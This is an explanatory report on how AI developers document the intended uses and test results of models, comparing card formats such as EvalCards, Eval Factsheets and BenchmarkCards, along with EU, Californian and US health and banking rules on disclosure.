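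Matthew Arnold and colleagues proposed *FactSheets* in 2019 as suppliers' declarations about a whole AI service, which can combine several models. The form includes fields about customers' workflows, how usage data is stored, and monitoring, so it suits a finished product such as the clinic's chatbot. Dhar and colleagues find FactSheets less suitable for a language model on its own, because many of the fields depend on a particular deployment.

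Caut and colleagues propose a *prompt card* to document the instructions given to a model. It keeps the model card's section on intended use and adds sections on the prompt, the data and the background information that the model receives. The developer also records exactly which language model the product uses. In their football example, the card shows that "below average" means below average for a professional.

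Caut and colleagues leave the sections on metrics and evaluation data out of their prompt card, and argue that a good prompt card can be an effective alternative to benchmarks for judging generated text. A prompt card can help a reader understand why a product's text reads as it does, but finding out how often a clinic's chatbot misses an emergency still requires testing the chatbot.

### Hugging Face's version

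Many developers publish their models on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and data, where the model card is a text file stored with the model. Hugging Face's *Building a model card* recommends a section called "Intended uses & limitations" for the languages, fields and domains where the model can be applied. Developers can also list uses that are out of scope or that the model will probably handle poorly. Both the card and its individual sections are optional.

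Hugging Face's fuller template has separate headings for direct use, downstream use and out-of-scope use. Direct use means using the model as it is, and downstream use means training it further or building it into another product, such as the clinic's chatbot. The distinction is useful for general-purpose models because a developer may be happy for a company to build and test a medical product based on its model, but not for patients to use the model directly.

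A developer can fill in these fields without having tested anything. The same is true of the labels at the top of a card, which the Hugging Face website reads automatically. The card for CamemBERT, for example, labels it as a French model trained on a dataset called Oscar. Visitors can filter models by language, and a search for French returns the models that developers labelled French, whether or not anyone has tested them in French. Developers can also include evaluation results in these labels, which would be better evidence if they specified the language of the test.

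### System cards

Large AI developers often publish a *system card* with a new release. The card covers the whole product, including any filters and rules around the model, so it can describe protections that a card about the model alone would leave out.

In its system card for ChatGPT Images 2.5, an image generator, OpenAI warns that the new version's greater realism could, without safeguards, make deepfakes of real people, places or events more convincing. OpenAI's policies prohibit such images, and it has protections that act on both the user's text and the image itself. This is useful information about permitted use and how OpenAI enforces it, but an advertising agency planning a lawful poster would need different evidence, such as how reliably the model spells a slogan in Portuguese.

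Developers can also describe training in a way that readers may mistake for testing. Dhar and colleagues examined the public documentation for Google's Gemini Flash 2.0, from December 2024. The documentation listed the languages the model was "trained to work on" but did not say whether Google had tested it in those languages. One published score came from a speech test covering 21 languages, so Google evidently did some multilingual testing. But that single score, 39.2, does not show how well the model did in any one language or whether it could write in it.

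Google also mentioned a review by an internal safety committee in its release announcement, but did not specify the risks assessed, the tests used, or the findings.

### A card for a model with one task

In November 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a much more specific card for a classifier that estimates whether an image shows child sexual abuse. Platforms already compare uploads with digital fingerprints of known images, but this does not detect new material. The card has separate sections for intended uses, performance by demographic group, known limitations and testing with partners.

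ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) describes OpenAI's model card as the first for such a classifier. ROOST makes free safety software and worked with OpenAI on the launch, so it is not neutral, but the disclosures it lists are concrete. The results cover photographs and AI-generated images. OpenAI acknowledges weaker performance for the youngest children and some demographic groups, and lists video as untested.

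The most important disclosure is how detection rates differ by racial group. In *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) report that the classifier's main signal detected about 61.3% of abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups reported. An overall detection rate would have hidden this gap. They credit OpenAI for publishing the figures but want it to find the cause of the gap and improve the results. They cannot tell whether rival classifiers do any better, because the developers of those classifiers publish no model cards.

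According to ROOST, the card also explains why precision, the share of alerts that are correct, can be very different on a real platform. The main reason is easy to see with invented numbers. Suppose a classifier detects 90% of abuse images and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. On a test with 1,000 images of each kind,

precision = 900 ÷ (900 + 10) = 98.9%

On a platform where one upload in 10,000 is an abuse image, a million uploads contain 100 such images and 999,900 harmless ones:

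precision = 90 ÷ (90 + 9,999) = 0.9%

The classifier is equally accurate on each kind of image in both cases. A platform that saw only the first figure might plan for almost no false alarms, then find that its reviewers had to check more than 100 images for each correct alert.

Such a card is feasible because the classifier takes one kind of input and makes one kind of prediction, so the developer can list the likely sources of error and report a detection rate for each. For a language model, "detection rate" has no single meaning, and a table of results by age, race and sex would leave out most of what buyers want to know. Newer formats therefore organise the information by test.

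### EvalCards

An EvalCard is a short summary of one model's tests. Dhar and colleagues based the format on a review of 68 papers about problems in evaluation reporting. Each card has fields for the types of input and output tested, the languages tested, safety results, risk assessments by outsiders and the developer's notes. For each ability, it lists the benchmark, metric, score and prompting method.

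The prompting columns show which results are *zero-shot*, meaning the prompt contained no worked examples. In the card for OLMo 2, a small open model, the score on the MMLU exam is zero-shot, while the score on the PopQA test comes from prompts with 15 worked examples. Zero-shot results are more relevant to a company whose customers will just type a question.

The same card shows how a correctly completed field can still hide a limit. OLMo 2's safety score of 80.6 is an average over six datasets, and Dhar and colleagues could not find the individual scores. Five scores of 95 and one of 8.6 would give the same average. The clinic would want to know if the low score was for handling requests for dangerous medical advice.

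EvalCards have no field for intended use, so they complement model cards rather than replace them. Dhar and colleagues want each EvalCard to be easy to find next to its model, with a link to a form for disputing its claims and a named team to respond. They call the format preliminary and have not yet tested whether readers find it useful.

### Reading the card for Qwen3-4B-Base

Qwen3-4B-Base is a small open model that the Chinese company Alibaba released in April 2025. Dhar and colleagues compiled its EvalCard themselves from public documents. They entered "N.A" where they could not find the information, so "N.A" may mean either that nobody ran a test or that nobody published the result.

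| Field | Entry | What a buyer can conclude | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output | Text | The scores concern written questions and answers | Photographs and speech |
| Languages | 63, including Portuguese | Benchmarks cited for the model cover Portuguese | How good its Portuguese is |
| Knowledge | 77.3 on MMLU-Redux, 41.7% on GPQA-Diamond | It does much worse on GPQA-Diamond's difficult science questions | Advising a patient or customer |
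| Mathematics | 84.8 on MATH-500, 25.0% and 19.1% on two years of AIME, a US competition | Harder competition problems are a weakness | Explaining mistakes to a pupil |
| Programming | 21.3 on LiveCodeBench, 842 on CodeForces | It is not a strong competitive programmer | Maintaining a company's software |
| Instructions and tools | 81.2% on IFEval, 57.6 on BFCL | It can follow many of the instructions tested | Carrying out a long task reliably |
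| Safety | N.A | Nothing | Whether it gives dangerous answers |
| Outside risk assessment | N.A | Nothing | Whether anyone independent has checked it |

The language field needs the most careful reading. Alibaba announced training in 119 languages but did not clearly identify which ones it had tested. Dhar and colleagues had to look up the languages in each cited benchmark, and they counted 63. That leaves at least 56 training languages with no identified test. Even for the 63, the card has no scores by language, and none of the eleven benchmarks in its table of abilities is labelled as multilingual. The clinic can see that Portuguese is listed, but it has no Portuguese result to compare with another model's.

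The metric is missing for six of the eleven benchmarks. All the scores are in the "alternative prompting" column, but only because Dhar and colleagues could not establish whether they were zero-shot, so a buyer should not conclude that the model received worked examples.

For example, the card reports a score of 25.0% on the 2024 AIME, which has 30 questions. That would be 7.5 correct answers, so the score is presumably an average over several attempts, but the card does not give the number of attempts. A customer who asks a question once gets one answer rather than an average, and would want to know how much the attempts varied.

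Some advertised abilities have no clear evidence behind them. Alibaba's announcement and the model's page described the model as good at creative writing, role-play and long conversations, but Dhar and colleagues could not clearly connect each claim to a test. A games company that wanted to use the model for storytelling would have to run its own trial to find out whether it writes good stories.

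The scores may even come from a different model. A *base* model has not been through post-training, so 81.2% on an instruction-following test would be surprisingly high. The figures look more like those of Qwen3-4B, the post-trained version with almost the same name. A buyer should check the version against the developer's own results before using any row of the card.

If the scores are for the model being offered, a company that needs help with English mathematics problems has good reason to try it. The card does not justify using the model with patients in any language.

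### Factsheets for the test itself

A benchmark has limits that apply to every model tested on it. An Eval Factsheet describes an evaluation through answers to 27 questions in five groups: who made it and why (context), what it measures (scope), what data it uses (structure), how it works (method), and how reliable and valid it is (alignment). Developers can attach the same factsheet to any number of model cards instead of describing the benchmark again in each one.

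The scope questions cover abilities such as mathematical problem-solving, properties such as accuracy, fairness or safety, and the types of input and output. Under context, evaluators choose a purpose, which Bordes and colleagues divide into improving a model, choosing between models, deciding whether to deploy one, and doing research. A quick test that helps programmers find faults may be a poor basis for a hospital's decision to buy a model.

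Their sample factsheets state unusually clearly what a test is not good for. HumanEval, for example, has 164 Python programming problems and checks whether the code runs correctly. According to its factsheet, it is unsuitable for judging production code, because it does not test style, documentation or security. It is also unsuitable for comparing programming languages or assessing the design of complex systems. The note about security would have helped anyone who assumed that working code was secure, as in the Copilot case in the previous section.

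MT-Bench has 80 two-part questions, and GPT-4 judges the answers. According to the factsheet, MT-Bench is unsuitable for assessing specialist expertise or safety and covers only English. These limits appear among the known limitations near the end, not with the scope questions, so a reader who stops at "conversational ability" could easily miss them.

The MT-Bench factsheet also describes the test as both a set of 80 questions and a continuously updated arena. These descriptions are hard to reconcile, and the difference matters when comparing an old score with a new one. Bordes and colleagues wrote the example themselves, which suggests that even people who know the form well can fill it in confusingly.

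### Two proposals called BenchmarkCards

Two groups have used the name BenchmarkCards for different documents. Anna Sokol and colleagues proposed the first in 2024 to clarify what a language-model benchmark measures and how to interpret its results. An EvalCard instead summarises one model's results across many benchmarks.

Raman and colleagues proposed the second, which focuses on assumptions, in 2026. The benchmark's author fills in one column once. Anyone who wants to use a model then adds another column, marking which of the author's assumptions hold in their own setting. The table is a shortened version of Raman and colleagues' example, which is based on the British trial in which members of the public used medical chatbots.

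| Question | Benchmark author's answer | Does it hold in use? |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the examples? | Seven experienced doctors wrote or reviewed them | No, patients write their own messages |
| Do the examples contain all the necessary information? | Yes | Partly, since patients may omit or misreport things |
| Is there one message or a conversation? | One message | No, there is a conversation |
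| Is the model's answer the final decision? | Yes | No, the user decides |
| What outcome does the test measure? | How often the model chooses the right diagnosis or treatment | No, the result also depends on what users do |

A deployer could see before recruiting any patients that none of the five assumptions fully holds. The form cannot show how much each difference will reduce accuracy, so Raman and colleagues recommend testing in stages. The clinic would first collect some real messages and conversations and see how the model handles them. If the results were good enough, the clinic would then study what patients do with the advice, starting with the assumptions that matter most and have the least evidence.

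Raman and colleagues answer the objection that this takes too many resources by noting that the early checks need only a few samples. That is convincing for checking patients' messages but less so for checking their decisions, which may require a behavioural study or a randomised trial. Another objection is that practitioners already know about these differences. They may well know that patients write less clearly than doctors, but they probably don't know whether this matters more than the switch to a conversation, a question the form at least prompts them to ask.

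The published example also has gaps. It has no question about language, so a clinic in Lisbon could complete it without noticing that the test was in English. The form includes a question about the benchmark's intended use case, but the sample answer describes what the test measures, which is how well the model identifies conditions and courses of action. A benchmark author who followed this example would not tell readers which decisions the score can support. Raman and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet shown how the cards affect deployment.

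### Evaluation Cards and the path to a score

Even a reader with all these documents may not know exactly which test a score comes from. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *EVALUATION CARDS*, address this with a website that combines benchmark descriptions, test results and information about models. Despite the similar name, it is separate from EvalCards. It attaches every score to a path with up to five levels:

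1. The *family* is a group of related benchmarks.
2. The *composite* is a named collection that presents several benchmarks together. Some benchmarks do not belong to one.
3. The *benchmark* is a particular test with its own data and scoring method.
4. The *split* is a part of the benchmark, such as algebra or Python.
5. The *metric* is the scoring rule.

For example, someone might report that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on MATH. The website files this result under the MATH family, then the Artificial Analysis collection, the MATH-500 benchmark, the advanced mathematics split and accuracy. So the score is good evidence of accuracy on that split of MATH-500. A school interested in geometry would have to look for a geometry split, and might find a very different score or none.

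The website also flags scores that lack settings needed to repeat the test, and it measures how much of a benchmark's documentation is available. It shows whether the developer or an outsider reported the result, and notes when reports of the same test disagree or use different settings. It accepts incomplete records and does not grade developers.

The warning about disagreement uses a fixed 5% threshold, and Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that this does not account for chance. Scores of 18 and 20 correct answers on a 30-question test would trigger the warning, although the difference could easily be luck. It would not appear for scores of 80% and 82% on a 10,000-question test, even though chance would rarely produce that gap. Readers therefore need the number of questions as well as the warning.

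The cards let policymakers choose a plain-language summary and researchers see the detailed settings. If the prompt is missing, the summary reads "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." Each benchmark has a short note on what it measures, its main caveat and who it is for. Reuel and colleagues report that the people they interviewed liked the cards, but a systematic study of whether readers understand them better has yet to be done.

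Software collects much of the information automatically. For the benchmark descriptions, it extracts text from papers and websites, a language model arranges the text into cards, and a further step checks the facts. This process cannot recover test conditions that nobody wrote down, but it spares developers from filling in another form, a burden that Reuel and colleagues see as one reason earlier formats did not spread.

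### Whether anyone can list the uses of a general-purpose model

Developers of general-purpose models can reasonably object that nobody can list all the uses of such a model. A long list of intended uses would soon be out of date. A list of exclusions might be worse, because if a developer rules out legal and financial advice but doesn't mention medicine, a clinic may assume that medical use is approved.

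The objection is much weaker for tests. A developer may not know who will use its model next year, but it knows which questions it asked, in which languages and with which prompts. If it ran 40 benchmarks, it has to write 40 entries, however many uses the model has. Raman and colleagues similarly argue that benchmark authors can answer factual questions about a test without anticipating any particular use of it.

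Readers can also use a complete list of tested conditions to identify what was not tested. If the clinic finds no Portuguese, photographs or long conversations on the list, it knows that it needs other evidence, even if the developer never considered use in clinics.

This leaves most of the work to the deployer, who has to notice which differences matter. A large hospital may have staff who can do this, but a small clinic may not. The "relevant factors" entry in the original model card offers a partial solution. A developer cannot list every use, but it can list conditions that often affect language models, such as language, input length and number of messages, and mark which ones it tested. It can also name a few uses it knows are common or dangerous, including medical advice.

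The invented developer in the first section could write an entry as short as this: "We tested the March version on English exam questions with four possible answers, one question at a time, with five sample questions in the prompt. We did not test other languages, photographs, conversations or advice to patients. If you plan to use the model for any of these, test it first."

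## What laws and official guidance require

A developer could write the short entry at the end of the previous section in a few minutes, but none of the main rules in the European Union or the United States requires publishing one for a general-purpose model. Those rules mostly require information about a model's intended and prohibited uses. The most detailed testing requirements apply to particular products, such as medical software, and changed in both the European Union and the United States in 2026.

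| Rule | Who discloses | To whom | Applies | If they don't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The system's provider | Organisations that use it | From December 2027 or August 2028 | Fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | The model's provider | Downstream providers, and authorities on request | Since August 2025 | The same maximum fine |
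| EU AI Act, training summary | The model's provider | The public | Since August 2025 | The same maximum fine |
| California SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | The public | Since January 2026 | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers only |
| US health software rule (HTI-1) | Developers of certified health record software | Users of the software | January 2025 to 28 December 2026 | Corrective action or loss of certification |
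| NIST AI 800-2 (draft) | Anyone who runs benchmarks | Readers of the results | Voluntary | Nothing |

### Intended purpose in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, defines a system's *intended purpose* as the use that its provider intends, including the specific context and conditions. The provider is the company that develops the system, or has someone develop it, and supplies it under its own name. The provider's instructions, technical documentation and sales material determine the intended purpose. A company that advertises its chatbot for medical triage would therefore find it hard to rely on a line in the manual saying that the chatbot is only for entertainment.

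A provider can state a purpose without having tested the system for it, as the developer in the first section did with customer support. But the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to test them against measures and thresholds that suit the intended purpose. High-risk systems include those for choosing job applicants, assessing credit and triaging emergency patients, as well as many medical devices. The training and test data must also reflect the place and setting of use, as far as the purpose requires.

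Under Article 13, the provider must pass on much of this information in the instructions for use. The items that matter most for scope are:

- the intended purpose
- the accuracy that the provider measured and that users can expect, with the metric and any known circumstances that could change it
- foreseeable misuse that could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights
- where appropriate, performance for the particular groups on whom the system will be used
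- where appropriate, the kind of input the system needs and relevant facts about the training and test data.

This comes close to a full scope statement. "Where appropriate" leaves the provider some room to omit results by group, and Article 13 sets no minimum accuracy. The provider gives the instructions to the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system in its work, but not to patients. The deployer must follow them.

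### How a deployer can become the provider

Under Article 25, a deployer that makes a system high-risk by changing its purpose counts as the system's provider. The deployer must then do the testing, write the documentation and meet the provider's other obligations.

Suppose the Lisbon clinic buys a chatbot meant for opening hours and appointments, then uses it to decide which patients need emergency care. The clinic would probably become the provider of a high-risk system. If it had instead built the chatbot on a general-purpose model and run it under its own name, it would have been the provider from the start. Either way, the clinic could not rely on the 88% result on the exam questions, because it would have to provide evidence for the use it had chosen.

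The original supplier normally has to help the new provider with information and technical access, unless it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. This exception probably encourages suppliers to write broad exclusions to protect themselves. A buyer who reads "not for high-risk use" cannot tell whether the supplier tested such uses and got bad results or never tested them.

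These duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that the package appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July and took effect three days later. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates high-risk AI system rules*. National Law Review says the earlier date covers uses such as employment, education and credit, and the later one covers products such as medical devices. The Act mostly exempts systems already on the market by the date that applies to them, unless their design later changes significantly.

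In December 2026, a European clinic cannot yet demand instructions under Article 13. It can ask for the same information in its contract, and other laws, such as medical device rules, may already require some of it.

### What makers of general-purpose models must document

The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models started on time, in August 2025, although providers of models already on the market then have until August 2027 to comply. The European Commission has been able to fine providers since August 2026. Article 53 requires two sets of documents. The first is for the AI Office (the part of the Commission that supervises these models) and national authorities, and must cover the training and testing process and the evaluation results. The second is for downstream providers and must give them a good understanding of what the model can and cannot do.

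Annex XI lists the minimum documentation for authorities, and Annex XII lists the minimum for downstream providers. Both start with the tasks the model is intended to perform and the kinds of system it can go into. They also include the acceptable use policy, the types of input and output, and information about the data. Annex XI also covers evaluation strategies and results, but only for models with *systemic risk*, meaning the most capable ones. Annex XII does not mention evaluation results.

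Providers can use the standard *Model Documentation Form* to meet these duties. The form is part of the European Union's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025), a voluntary set of commitments for companies, and it shows who each item is for. Signatories routinely give downstream providers the items meant for them, but give authorities theirs only if the AI Office asks. The table shows the items most relevant to scope.

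| Information | Authorities | Downstream providers |
|---|---|---|
| Intended uses, or restricted ones | On request | Yes |
| Kinds of product the model can go into, or should not go into | On request | Yes |
| Acceptable use policy | On request | Yes |
| Types of input | On request | Yes |
| Maximum size of input | On request, AI Office only | Yes |
| Type of data, where it came from in broad terms, and how the provider cleaned it | On request | Yes |
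| Domains, regions and languages of the training, testing and validation data | On request | No |
| How the provider obtained and selected the data | On request | No |
| Evaluation results | No field | No field |

In the field for intended uses, a provider describes either the uses it intends or the uses it restricts or prohibits. It may enter "N/A" if both are incompatible with the model's licence. The field for kinds of product similarly lets the provider list either suitable or unsuitable kinds. A provider can therefore complete both fields without recommending the model for anything. For example, a downstream provider could learn that it may not use the model for surveillance without learning whether the developer had customer support or medicine in mind.

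A provider can fill in the form correctly by listing only prohibited uses, but this arguably doesn't give everything the law requires. The annexes require the tasks that the model is "intended to perform" and don't offer a list of prohibitions as an alternative. The code itself states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

The form has no field for the domains in which the provider evaluated the model. In the closest field, the provider describes in about 200 words what the training, testing and validation data covered, including regions, languages, and domains such as healthcare or law. A careful provider could explain there that the training data covered fifty languages and the test data only English. But because one description covers all three sets of data, a provider could also write "many domains and languages" without saying which ones it tested. The provider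 need not give a score for any domain or language.

Downstream providers don't automatically get even this description. The company that builds the clinic's chatbot would learn that the training data was text from the web and how the developer filtered it, but not how much of it was in Portuguese or whether any of the tests were in Portuguese.

If a company building on a model asks for more information, signatories to the code must provide what it needs to understand the model's capabilities and limitations for its own product, normally within 14 days. They can withhold trade secrets, and the company has to know what to ask. A firm building a medical chatbot could reasonably ask, "In which languages did you test medical advice, and what were the results?", and "none" would be a useful answer. The code only encourages signatories to consider publishing such information, but if many companies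 asked, developers would probably find it easier to publish the answers than to reply to each company.

Signatories also have to keep the documentation up to date and store old versions until ten years after the model's release. A regulator investigating an accident in 2030 could then read what a provider had written about the 2026 version, though the form might not contain useful information.

Providers of free and open-source models do not have to prepare either set of documents unless the model has systemic risk. Someone who builds a product on a small open model may therefore have no legal right to this information, although developers of such models often publish more than the form requires.

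### The public summary of training content

Article 53 requires every provider, including open-source providers, to publish a summary of the model's training data. It is the only information about the model's contents that all providers must publish under the article. The AI Office issued a template for the summary in July 2025. In it, providers describe the types of content and the languages, name the main datasets, and list the largest web domains they collected text from.

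"Domain" here means an internet address, not a field such as medicine. A list of addresses can still help a buyer like the Lisbon clinic decide what to test first, for example if very few of the sites are from Portugal. But the summary is mainly meant to help copyright holders and others with legal interests in the data. It covers the scope of training, and a provider can complete it without evaluating the model.

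### California's law on frontier models

California's frontier AI law, Senate Bill 53, has applied since 1 January 2026 and covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers must publish a report before or when they release a new frontier model. The report must include the model's supported languages, output types, intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Developers can put this information in a system card or model card.

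Unlike the European form, the California law requires public disclosure of both intended uses and restrictions. It does not require evidence that the model works for the intended uses or in the supported languages. Meta's model card for Llama 4, which lists 12 supported languages and gives one averaged multilingual score, has enough detail about languages to satisfy such a requirement.

Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, and say how far outside evaluators were involved. The law is meant to prevent catastrophes, not to help buyers choose a product, so a report can cover weapons in detail without including any evidence about customer support.

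Only large developers face the civil penalty, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. A smaller company that trains a frontier model has the same basic duty to publish but faces no fine under this law if it doesn't.

### Model cards for medical software in the United States

The most detailed US federal requirements on scope apply to software used in hospitals and doctors' practices, and they end on 28 December 2026. They come from the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which certifies electronic health record software. Certification is voluntary, but hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes.

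Since January 2025, a rule known as HTI-1 (ONC, 2024) has required developers whose certified software includes a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, to show users 31 facts about the tool, called *source attributes*. These include the tool's purpose, intended patients, known risks and training data, how the developer validated it, and how well it performed (Nonalgorithmic, *Who is exposed when the label comes off?*, 2026). ONC and others call this set of facts an "AI model card".

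Several attributes cover tests on data other than the developer's own, including where the tests took place and who ran them. A hospital considering Epic's sepsis model could use these entries to check whether anyone had tested it on patients like its own. The rule did not require developers to run outside tests, and they could mark those attributes as unavailable. A hospital that saw this would have known that it had to do the first outside test itself.

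The rule covered only tools that the developer supplied as part of certified software, as Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) notes. A chatbot that a hospital bought separately from another company did not need a card.

ONC initially promoted the cards. Its *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) urged clinicians to tell their managers and software developers to "show me the source attributes!" In December 2025, the agency proposed a rule, HTI-5, that would abolish the cards.

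### The dispute over removing the cards

ONC gave four reasons, which the California Department of Justice (2026) quotes and disputes in a letter signed by Attorney General Rob Bonta.

The agency mainly argued that hardly anyone used the cards. It said that most clinicians lack the time or technical background to use them, and that no public evidence showed that even one doctor, nurse or administrator had "accessed, recorded, or modified a single source attribute". Bonta replied that health providers had told his office how much they needed clear information from software companies. In an inquiry that began in 2022, many hospitals said they relied on the vendor's assurance that a tool was ethical and unbiased, and generally had little insight into how it worked. He also cited a survey by the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, in which about 90% of more than 150 respondents rated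 transparency as important.

These answers show that hospitals want information, but they don't show that hospitals read the model cards. People can rate transparency as important in a survey and never open a card, and the California inquiry began more than two years before the cards became compulsory. ONC's evidence is also weak, because the cards had been compulsory for less than a year when it made its proposal, and a hospital committee that reads a card before buying a tool leaves no public record of it. Nonalgorithmic reports that some commenters made a similar point, that the real readers are the people who buy and oversee software rather than doctors on shift.

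ONC also argued that the expected savings and benefits had not appeared, and that no published research showed the cards had improved how health organisations evaluate and use AI. Bonta objected that the agency had no other evidence, and that cards providers find hard to use should be improved rather than abolished. His suggestion is reasonable. A hospital buyer might need a page on where the tool was tested and how well it did, with the remaining attributes in an appendix. But improving the cards would not satisfy someone who thinks a rule should be dropped unless its benefits are proven.

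Third, software developers complained that other technology companies selling similar AI tools did not have to provide cards. This was true, and it put certified developers at some disadvantage. Bonta answered that almost all non-federal acute care hospitals and about three-quarters of office-based doctors use certified software, so ONC's standards influence the whole industry. He warned against setting requirements by the "lowest common denominator". ONC could not have removed the disadvantage by requiring cards from every company, because its certification programme covers only companies that take part.

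Finally, ONC argued that removing the cards would promote innovation by reducing the burden on developers. Bonta argued that some of the burden would move to hospitals. A federal rule against discrimination requires hospitals to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use factors such as race, sex or age, and the cards helped them do this. He also expected trustworthy tools to spread faster if the cards stayed. Neither side measured these effects, but it is probably less work for one developer to describe its test than for hundreds of hospitals to each try to reconstruct it.

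### The final rule

ONC released the final version of HTI-5 on 26 October 2026. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the rule removes the cards completely, along with developers' duties to manage the risks of their predictive tools and keep the information up to date. *Department of Health and Human Services*, a report to Congress by the US Government Accountability Office, gives the effective date as 28 December 2026. The old requirements formally remain in force until then.

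ONC did retreat on other parts of its plan. Its fact sheet on the proposal, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, lists 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria for removal, and the final rule removes 14. But ONC did not change its mind about removing the cards, even though a large majority of the public comments on them opposed the removal, according to Nonalgorithmic. TechTarget reports that the American Hospital Association also opposed it. The association represents many of the organisations that ONC said were not reading the cards, so its opposition weakens the argument that hospitals had no use for them.

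In the final rule, ONC repeated that clinicians rarely opened the cards and that the burden discouraged investment. It added that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, and for the rule against discrimination. Nonalgorithmic points out that many tools built into health records fall outside the FDA's device review. For those tools, the rule against discrimination is the main remaining federal safeguard, but a hospital can comply with it without finding out how often a sepsis alert misses cases.

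The government's estimate of $1.55 billion in savings covers all of HTI-5, so it does not show what the cards cost. A fair comparison would need the cost of the cards and an estimate of what hospitals will now spend to get the information themselves.

Developers may continue to provide the cards voluntarily. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 attributes into their purchase contracts and ask for them again with every update. A large hospital group can probably insist on this, but a small rural hospital, with less bargaining power and fewer staff to run its own tests, may have to accept whatever the vendor offers.

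### Guidance for banks

US bank regulators asked for similar information long before language models were in common use. In 2011 guidance known as SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency warned that even a sound model can be risky if a bank uses it for the wrong purpose. They expected banks to get test results from vendors, along with an explanation of the product's limitations and of where its use might cause problems.

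In April 2026 the regulators replaced SR 11-7, their 2011 guidance on model risk, with new guidance that leaves out generative AI. The new guidance covers a statistical model that predicts loan defaults, but not a language model that answers customers' questions about loans. A bank is still responsible for what its chatbot tells customers, and the questions from the 2011 guidance are still good ones to ask a vendor.

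### NIST's draft on benchmarks

The US government's most direct advice on limiting claims to what was tested is NIST AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, a voluntary document published as a draft for public comment in January 2026. It covers how to choose and run benchmarks and how to analyse and report the results. NIST advises evaluators to start from what they need to find out, choose tests that fit, and claim only what those tests support.

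Those limits would allow the invented developer in the first section to claim that "the March version answered 88% of these English exam questions correctly," but not that "the model is ready to advise patients."

The draft covers how to evaluate a model and report the results, so it does not oblige a developer to test for any particular use or to publish anything. However, a buyer could write a contract that requires a vendor to follow the draft. The vendor would then have to explain how its tests relate to the buyer's intended use, and a false answer could breach the contract.

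## What published documentation contains

NIST's draft is voluntary, and developers have long been fairly free to choose what they disclose about their models. Several research teams have counted these disclosures. The share of model cards that mention unsuitable uses ranges from about 1% in one count to roughly 60% in another, probably because the teams looked at different models and used different counting rules.

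### Hugging Face cards in 2022

Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, found model cards for 32,111 of the 74,970 models on Hugging Face in October 2022. The models with cards made up 43% of the total but received 90.5% of the downloads. These figures are now mainly of historical interest because they date from just before the release of ChatGPT.

The researchers' software used keywords to identify the sections of each card. The table shows how many cards had four of these sections.

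| Section | All cards | 100 most-downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

In 2022, a model's documentation usually included some information about how the developer had trained it, but not how well it had performed in tests. Model cards for popular models were more complete, but even among the cards for the 100 most popular models, fewer than half had an evaluation section.

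The software then sorted the sentences in each section by topic. It found a description of the test data in 37.8% of the evaluation sections, so the share of all cards with such a description was about

15.4% × 37.8% = 5.8%

The software recognised results in only 26.9% of the evaluation sections, so at least 35% apparently contained neither data nor results. This suggests that the software missed some, and the true share with results may be higher. Developers who gave results tended to give one average for the whole test set.

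Of the sections on use that developers had filled in, 58.2% described what the model was for, and only 8.1% mentioned improper or out-of-scope uses. Some developers put their warnings under limitations instead. Among the top 100 cards, 89.2% of the limitations sections, but only about 35 of the cards, had a disclaimer, such as a note that a medical model is not a diagnostic tool.

Counts like these don't measure the quality of what is present. Of the 639 sections on environmental impact, 542 matched a template that model-building software had filled in automatically. A search for limitations likewise counts "this model may make mistakes" and "we tested this model only on English tweets" equally, although only the second would help a buyer.

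### The most-downloaded open-weight models in 2026

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most downloaded open-weight models, meaning models anyone can download and run, on 11 January 2026. Of these, 498 (99.6%) had a model card. The 2022 figure was 43%, but it includes thousands of models that hardly anyone used, so the rise is not a fair measure of progress.

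Licences were also common, at 85.0%, but the researchers counted an acceptable use policy for only 21.2% of the models. This figure depends heavily on their decision to exclude Alibaba's usage policy for its Qwen models, which neither the cards nor the licences mention. Qwen models make up 96 of the 500, so including them would raise the total from 106 to 202, or 40.4%. Excluding them is reasonable, since a company that reads only the card and the licence would not learn about Alibaba's policy. But the 21.2% is therefore the share of models whose card or licence mentions a policy, and the share that have one is higher.

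Chae and colleagues found no link between a model's popularity and the depth of its documentation. Downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in depth (R² below 0.01). The developer mattered much more. Meta and Google used many of the keywords, while Alibaba used few.

"Depth" here means the number of keywords about safety and governance, taken from a NIST list of risks such as harmful bias and help with making weapons. A card would get no credit for listing every language and task in its tests, but it could get credit for a vague warning. Chae and colleagues themselves criticize warnings such as "may generate harmful content" that cite no test or observed failure.

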